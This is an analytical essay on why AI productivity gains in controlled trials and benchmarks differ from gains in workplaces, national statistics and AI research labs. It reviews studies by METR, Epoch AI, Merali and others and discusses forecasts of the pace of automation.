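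METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the uplift in value, partly because some of the work would never have happened without AI. One staff member reviewed eight pull requests and judged that this was true of three and a half of them, which made up 47% of the estimated hours. METR also compared 34 of the language model's time estimates with people's estimates, and the model's tended to be longer.

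The transcripts also leave out the rest of the working day. In METR's example, a researcher who codes four times as fast for half of the day and spends the other half in meetings gets a total uplift of 2.5 times. But that figure measures uplift on new tasks, the work the researcher now does with AI. If the researcher had also spent half of each day coding before AI, the old day's work would now take five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6 times.

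However, the transcripts suggest that controlled studies may understate what AI can do in one respect. The person with the largest time saving usually had more than two agents working at once, while the others mostly had one. METR's first trial gave developers one task at a time, which left little room for running agents in parallel. METR cannot tell how much of the extra output was valuable, since parallel agents may mostly do the less important jobs.

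Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. In spring 2025, 2% of the contributors' working days produced work estimated to need more than 24 hours without AI, and a year later 8% did. No engineer could do that much in a day by hand, so the increase is good evidence that AI has expanded what engineers produce. Epoch AI warns that the estimated hours are an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

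### Forecasting from better models

Acemoglu's forecast and Tamkin and McCrory's both hold AI's abilities fixed for ten years. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, instead tried to measure how much workers gain as models improve. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions that took about 26 minutes on average. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no AI. Participants earned $15 for acceptable work and $30 for work that expert graders scored at least 5 out of 7.

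Across all 13 models, AI raised basic earnings per minute by 81% and work quality by 0.34 standard deviations. Each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8%, although the p-value of 0.04 implies a confidence interval from almost zero to about 15%.

The gains were much smaller on tasks with several steps and outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it to someone. AI raised total earnings, including bonuses, by $1.58 a minute on analysis and writing tasks but by only $0.34 on multi-step tasks, a gain not distinguishable from zero. Each year of model progress cut the time for analysis and writing by 10.7%, compared with an uncertain 4.8% for multi-step tasks. But participants could only exchange text with a chatbot, so they had to operate the tools themselves. The result is therefore weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, which can use such tools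 directly.

Better models did not lead to better finished work either. On the analysis and writing tasks, the models' own answers improved steadily with the computing power used to train them, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. People working with a model scored about 4.35 whichever one they used. They improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. As in Bean and colleagues' study of medical advice, testing the models alone would have greatly overstated what their users achieved.

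To forecast output, Merali started with the 81% gain in speed and assumed that tasks would keep getting 8% faster every year. Halfway through the decade, workers with AI would then be 175% faster than workers without it. Putting that figure into Acemoglu's formula gives a rise in US productivity of about 20% over ten years.

That figure depends on two changes to the formula. It leaves out the 23% for tasks worth handing to AI, which amounts to assuming that AI is used wherever it could be. And it uses a gain in speed where Acemoglu has a saving in cost. A saving can never exceed 100%, and working 175% faster saves 64% of the time. The same experiment therefore supports very different forecasts:

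| Calculation | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| Merali's forecast, with the 175% gain in speed | 19.9% |
| With the logarithm of the gain in speed | 11.5% |
| With the 64% saving in time | 7.2% |
| With the 64% saving in time and Acemoglu's 23% | 1.7% |

The logarithm is the better choice if people do much more of the tasks that become faster, and the time saving is better if they do the same work as before. Either way, Merali's forecast is too high for the experiment it comes from, unless effects outside the formula, such as faster research, make up the difference, as Merali suggests they might. Even the lowest figure in the table allows for continued progress in AI, so it is more than twice Acemoglu's forecast.

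### National productivity figures

If AI were already raising output by a large amount, the increase should eventually appear in national statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour in US businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Growth over the whole year was 2.4%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. Productivity is now about 5% higher than it would have been at the older rate.

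AI probably explains only a small part of that 5%. The period began three years before ChatGPT appeared, and *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the faster growth probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. The economists, who work at the Federal Reserve, describe AI's effect on productivity as small so far, although they finished most of their analysis in June 2026. Another Fed note (2026) points out that financial markets have reacted strongly to AI news, while output and employment figures show only limited signs of broad change.

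Data on individual industries show a similar pattern. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the faster productivity growth since late 2022. Productivity grew more in industries that used AI more, but this explained little of the change in overall growth. This relationship may not be an effect of AI, since industries already growing quickly may have been readier to adopt it.

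Economists disagree about how much of the productivity growth in the figures comes from AI. After a large upward revision to the data, Imas wrote in March 2026 that gains from AI were beginning to show. Feng (2026), in the Chinese outlet Yicai, quotes Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD, who found that total factor productivity did not explain the growth in output per hour in 2024 and 2025. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimated in an interview with Feng that AI had added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, roughly a tenth of the 5%.

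An effect that small is hard to find in quarterly data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put third-quarter productivity growth at 3.6%, then revised it to 4.9% a month later. Because these are annual rates, the revision raised the level of productivity by about 0.3%, more than half of the total effect that Furman attributes to AI over nearly seven years.

Growth in GDP is an even less reliable guide, because spending on AI adds to it whether or not anyone works faster. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate this effect. Spending on data centres and their equipment rose above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imports supplied most of the equipment, so the spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom brought the total effect to about 0.6%. Furman left any productivity gains from AI out of this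 calculation and described the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

Furman nevertheless expects larger gains. In the interview with Feng, Furman divided firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because their staff spend time working out how to use AI, as in a J-curve. Most have not yet used it on a large scale, and perhaps a tenth have found ways to benefit substantially. Furman's best guess was that productivity growth would settle at about 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. If AI accounted for that whole extra percentage point, its effect would be a little over half what Tamkin and McCrory calculated.

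We cannot yet tell from the national figures which of these forecasts is right. Acemoglu's amounts to less than 0.1 percentage points a year, too little to detect in data that change this much between releases. Tamkin and McCrory's would be large enough to detect, but it depends on a level of adoption that the economy has not reached. Growth of 2.5% would not prove Furman right about AI, because productivity has been growing almost that fast since before most firms had used it.

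## What the gap implies for the pace of automation

National statistics are too noisy to show how fast AI is changing work, so forecasts of automation depend heavily on how people interpret the gap between AI's gains in trials and in workplaces. Some forecasters expect the gap to persist because real work is messier than test tasks, people have to check the results, and other stages of the work limit output. They therefore expect automation to lag years behind what AI can do in a test. Others think most of the gap arises because people working beside AI forget to use it, misjudge it, overrule it or take too long to review its output. If so, the gap will shrink once AI does whole jobs, including the checking.

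### Time horizons and delegated work

Forecasts of automation often start from the time horizon, a measure of AI ability that METR introduced in March 2025. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. Over the long run, the best models' horizons have doubled every six to seven months.

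In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the time-horizon measure's main authors warned that people cannot hand over every task shorter than an AI's time horizon. Some work is worth delegating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, because mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Estimates of the horizon are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to more than 20.

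A rough calculation shows how much reliability matters. METR fits a curve that can be written like this:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% horizon, and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of five hours and succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, which makes k about 0.86. It would then reach 98% success only on tasks of about three minutes or less. Its horizon would have to double about 6.5 times before it was 98% reliable on five-hour tasks. That would take more than three years at the long-run pace, or slightly less than two years at the pace of the nine months before the METR note, when horizons grew about sixfold.

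This example supports a lag of years, but the lag shortens when AI improves faster. The 80% figure is invented, and METR's data cannot show whether the curve holds at very high success rates. The note estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks for each range of lengths.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR overestimates how long tasks take humans. METR recruited people mainly through its staff's professional contacts, paid them by the hour and gave them unfamiliar tasks. On problems from METR's own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times as fast as the recruits. If that were true of every task, a five-hour horizon would fall to between 17 minutes and one hour.

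A constant error would delay every milestone without changing the rate of growth. A tenfold error, for example, would delay them by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the long-run pace. Witkin replies that the error is probably larger for long tasks, where expertise saves more time, so growth may be slower too. In METR's original data, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Horizons also vary by kind of work, and are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software.

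Longer horizons have since made measurement harder. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure.

### Code that passes tests but not review

A model's work can also pass a test without being good enough to use. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, asks models to fix real problems from open-source projects and checks the fixes with automatic tests. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. The maintainers judged that about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

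METR estimated that the models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than on the tests, after adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency. When the maintainers reviewed human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, they approved only 68%, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score.

Some rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's standards, faults that better instructions might fix. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer can normally revise a change after review. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a basic limit on AI's abilities, though the gap may help explain why AI slowed developers in METR's first trial.

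The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the 24-point gap may not apply to late-2026 models. Maintainer approval rose more slowly than test scores from one model to the next, but that trend was not statistically significant when METR counted only the leading model at each date. OpenAI points out that tests can also be too strict, since developers often write them for one solution and they may reject another that works equally well. In METR's small check, this happened on one of 27 problems.

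### Right once or right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 recent models could answer easy questions consistently. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers asked each question six times and used the answers to calculate how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, which requires 16 right answers out of 16.

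The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but on average they passed the stricter test on only 86% of the groups. Small differences between models on a single try became large on the stricter test, where Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 29.4 percentage points, up from 6.6.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its single-try accuracy of 97.8% would give 16 right answers out of 16 only 70% of the time. The actual figure was 92%, because it got the same few questions wrong almost every time. People can work around predictable mistakes if they learn which tasks to keep for themselves, but asking the model again will not catch them. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and the rest from questions it sometimes got right.

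These results do not show that models are less reliable than people. The researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so errors are more common than on easy questions in general. People answered 91% of a sample of the questions correctly on one try, but nobody tested whether they could do so 16 times. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, so reliability may limit automation much more in work that depends on sight than in work with text.

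### Weak links in the economy

Even perfectly reliable AI could change the economy slowly if some essential work still needed people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the weak-link argument to the whole economy, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by:

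(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here σ is the elasticity. The table applies the formula to different shares of the economy:

| Tasks with unlimited productivity | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.3 | Gain in GDP if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | 0.9% | 2% |
| Cognitive work, a third of GDP | 19% | 50% |
| 95% of GDP | 261% | 1,900% |
| All of GDP | no limit | no limit |

The formula gives small gains until machines do nearly everything, but it holds the amount of other work fixed, as if everyone who lost a cognitive job stayed idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the 19% gain would become 78%. That assumption is optimistic, since a displaced accountant can't immediately do an electrician's job.

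Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth as machines gradually take over more tasks and speed up research. If machines keep improving at their historical rate, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its previous trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Neither simulation is a firm prediction, because both rely on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks machines took over in the past, and the faster one starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the actual rate.

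*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) concludes that growth will not accelerate much until AI has removed the vast majority of weak links. The history of computing offers some support for this. Computers have become about 100 million times as powerful since the early 1970s, while average US income has kept growing by about 2% a year (Conversable Economist, 2026).

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement about growth to different beliefs about these bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor (2026), for example, expects automation to happen earlier than Jones assumes, and therefore expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. The formula takes the share of automated work as an input, so it cannot settle that disagreement.

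### When a computer does the checking

In some work, people no longer need to check each step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At 1,000 lines every working day, a person would need nearly 70 years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

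People still chose the problem, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the work. Someone also has to confirm that the Lean statement is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading than checking the proof.

Reliability matters less when a model's output can be checked automatically. A model that finds a valid proof once in 100 attempts is still useful if a computer can cheaply reject the other 99. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the best models got at least one answer right in every group of questions, so a perfect checker could have picked out a right answer from each group. Most work has no such checker. Software tests are an imperfect one, since many changes that maintainers would have rejected still passed them.

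An invented example shows how much automatic checking could add. Suppose AI does some share of a team's tasks, and a person needs 20% of the original time to check each of them. The team needs every kind of task in the same proportions as before, and its members can do any of the remaining work:

| Share of tasks that AI does | Output if people check | Output if a computer checks |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
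| 50% | 1.7 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 3.6 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 4.8 times | 100 times |

If people check the work, output cannot exceed five times its original level, however good AI becomes. Automatic checking removes that limit but makes little difference while AI does only a quarter of the tasks. Today's workplaces are therefore a poor guide to how large the gains will be if AI can reliably check its own work. But human review does limit output for now, as in the companies where AI agents raised the amount of code by more than the amount of finished work.

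### From eight times the code to faster research

Gains may shrink less at AI companies, because their staff use the newest models heavily and many of their experiments produce a measurable result. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated what this implies for researcher uplift, the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total output. The note is Kwa's own opinion, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with it.

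Kwa started by assuming that researchers used to spend half of their time on code, that AI does not speed up the other half, and that the elasticity between the two is 1. Uplift is then:

U = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. For other elasticities, Kwa uses two equations, in which g is the factor by which AI speeds up coding:

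U = (β × g^(σ − 1) + 1 − β)^(1/(σ − 1))

M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1)

The elasticity makes very little difference to the uplift. At 0.5, researchers shift most of their time away from code, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding 23 times as fast. The time this frees for other work gives an uplift of 2.75. At an elasticity of 2, they spend more of their time coding, so a speedup of 4.8 times is enough, and the uplift is 2.91. The two effects nearly cancel when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eight.

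Other assumptions matter more. The rows on time spent coding apply Kwa's formula to shares that Kwa did not test, and the rest are from the note:

| Change to the starting assumptions | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 |
| AI speeds up important code less than unimportant code | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 lines where a person used one | 1.8 to 2.1 |
| Researchers used to spend 30% of their time on code | 1.9 |
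| Researchers used to spend 70% of their time on code | 4.3 |
| AI also makes other research work 1.3 times as fast | 3.2 |

The figure of 1.83 lines is a very uncertain estimate from METR's first trial of developers. The number of lines can also mean very little. In an extreme case, a 76,000-line version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared five days after the 17-million-line version. Researchers may also produce a lot of code that they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa thinks an uplift of less than 2 is possible but unlikely, and gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

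Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa cites a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and ten times the research labour would make it only 3.5 times as fast. This can explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its pace of progress, although its researchers may have been more than twice as productive.

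### Later figures from Anthropic

By the third quarter of 2026, daily code per engineer at Anthropic was more than 45 times its 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. Both figures come from a securities filing, as reported in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The 45-fold and earlier eightfold figures use different baselines and possibly different groups of staff, so they do not show a more than fivefold rise in one quarter.

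Kwa's method doesn't give a clear estimate for the later figure of 45 times the code. Uplift would be 3.7 at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7 at 1 and 12.2 at 2. The earlier estimate barely depended on the elasticity only because code had increased by a factor close to 7.4. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI would also have to make coding about 550 times as fast, which is hard to believe unless much of the new code is long-winded or of little value.

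Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% took no human time and the rest took as much as before, the same staff could do about 1.4 times as much work, as in the first row of the table on checking. The rapid rise since February matters more for forecasts than the current level, because each additional percentage point adds more to output than the one before.

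A more direct measure is how fast the company's models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal records, surveys and interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. If 80% of the extra pace came from AI, AI alone made progress about 1.8 times as fast as before, close to the 1.77 from Kwa's and Greenblatt's formulas.

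The agreement could be luck. METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. METR also measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers, where test scores are most likely to overstate how much work people can delegate.

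Even so, the assessment is evidence that gains do not always disappear before they reach a finished product, because a better model is the product an AI company is trying to make. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no bottleneck had yet appeared that would stop further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

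### Patel's and Erdil's forecasts

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the gains inside AI companies to grow very quickly. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel forecasts that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have said that such AI was at least most of a decade away.

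Patel changed position largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has learned to prove things but shows little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that this limitation matters less in AI research, where companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains better models, which an experiment can show without a new theory. This is a good reason to expect faster progress in AI research than in most office work, but the comparison with mathematics is imperfect. Lean can check a proof with little computation and near certainty, while an experiment on a large model may be expensive and measure only some of what users need.

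Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, expects automation to take longer than the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo does. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarises a debate between them. Erdil put the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. An intelligence explosion here means a rapid, AI-driven improvement in AI that produces systems more competent than any human expert. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

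Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 are dates for different events, so both could be right. AI could match every human expert by 2030 while many jobs remain unautomated for years, for example because companies have not reorganised or there are too few robots. Patel and Erdil probably do disagree about how soon AI will outperform experts, although Erdil's 20% covers a period that ends before Patel's deadline.

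In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) also accepts that current AI falls short in ordinary jobs. One objection comes from a reader who uses AI at work every day and sees nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that models' poor ability to learn limits their usefulness, and replies that it is wrong to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all white-collar work. Disappointing results in offices are therefore weak evidence against Patel's forecast, which depends on AI research. It would be much stronger evidence if measured progress at AI companies stopped accelerating even as AI led more of the research.

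Erdil's predictions for 2027 provide another test. They include AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Both tasks require the visual skills on which current models are least reliable.

### Why one discount cannot work

It would be convenient to multiply every laboratory result by the same number to predict the result in practice. Even within *Humanity's First Exam*, where the questions and conditions are identical, no single number works:

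| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.27 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% | 0.58 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 0.79 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 0.94 |

A forecaster who applied Fable 5.1's ratio to its successor would have predicted a score of 54% on the stricter test instead of 74%. The right discount also depends on the task. Gemini 4 Carbon was consistently right on 97.5% of the groups of mathematical and rule-following questions, but only 69.9% of the groups that tested vision.

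The discount can grow as AI improves. In the example of the team that checks AI's work, human checking keeps output 7% below what is possible when AI does 26% of the tasks, and 64% below when it does 90%. Better AI would therefore widen this gap if people kept checking everything, and automatic checking would close it.

A forecast needs separate estimates for each kind of work, and these will go out of date as models and working methods change. The most useful measurement would be how much human time a finished task still takes. The METR note on time horizons recommends recording how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and doing the remaining work by hand. Screen recordings and logs of AI use could provide this information.
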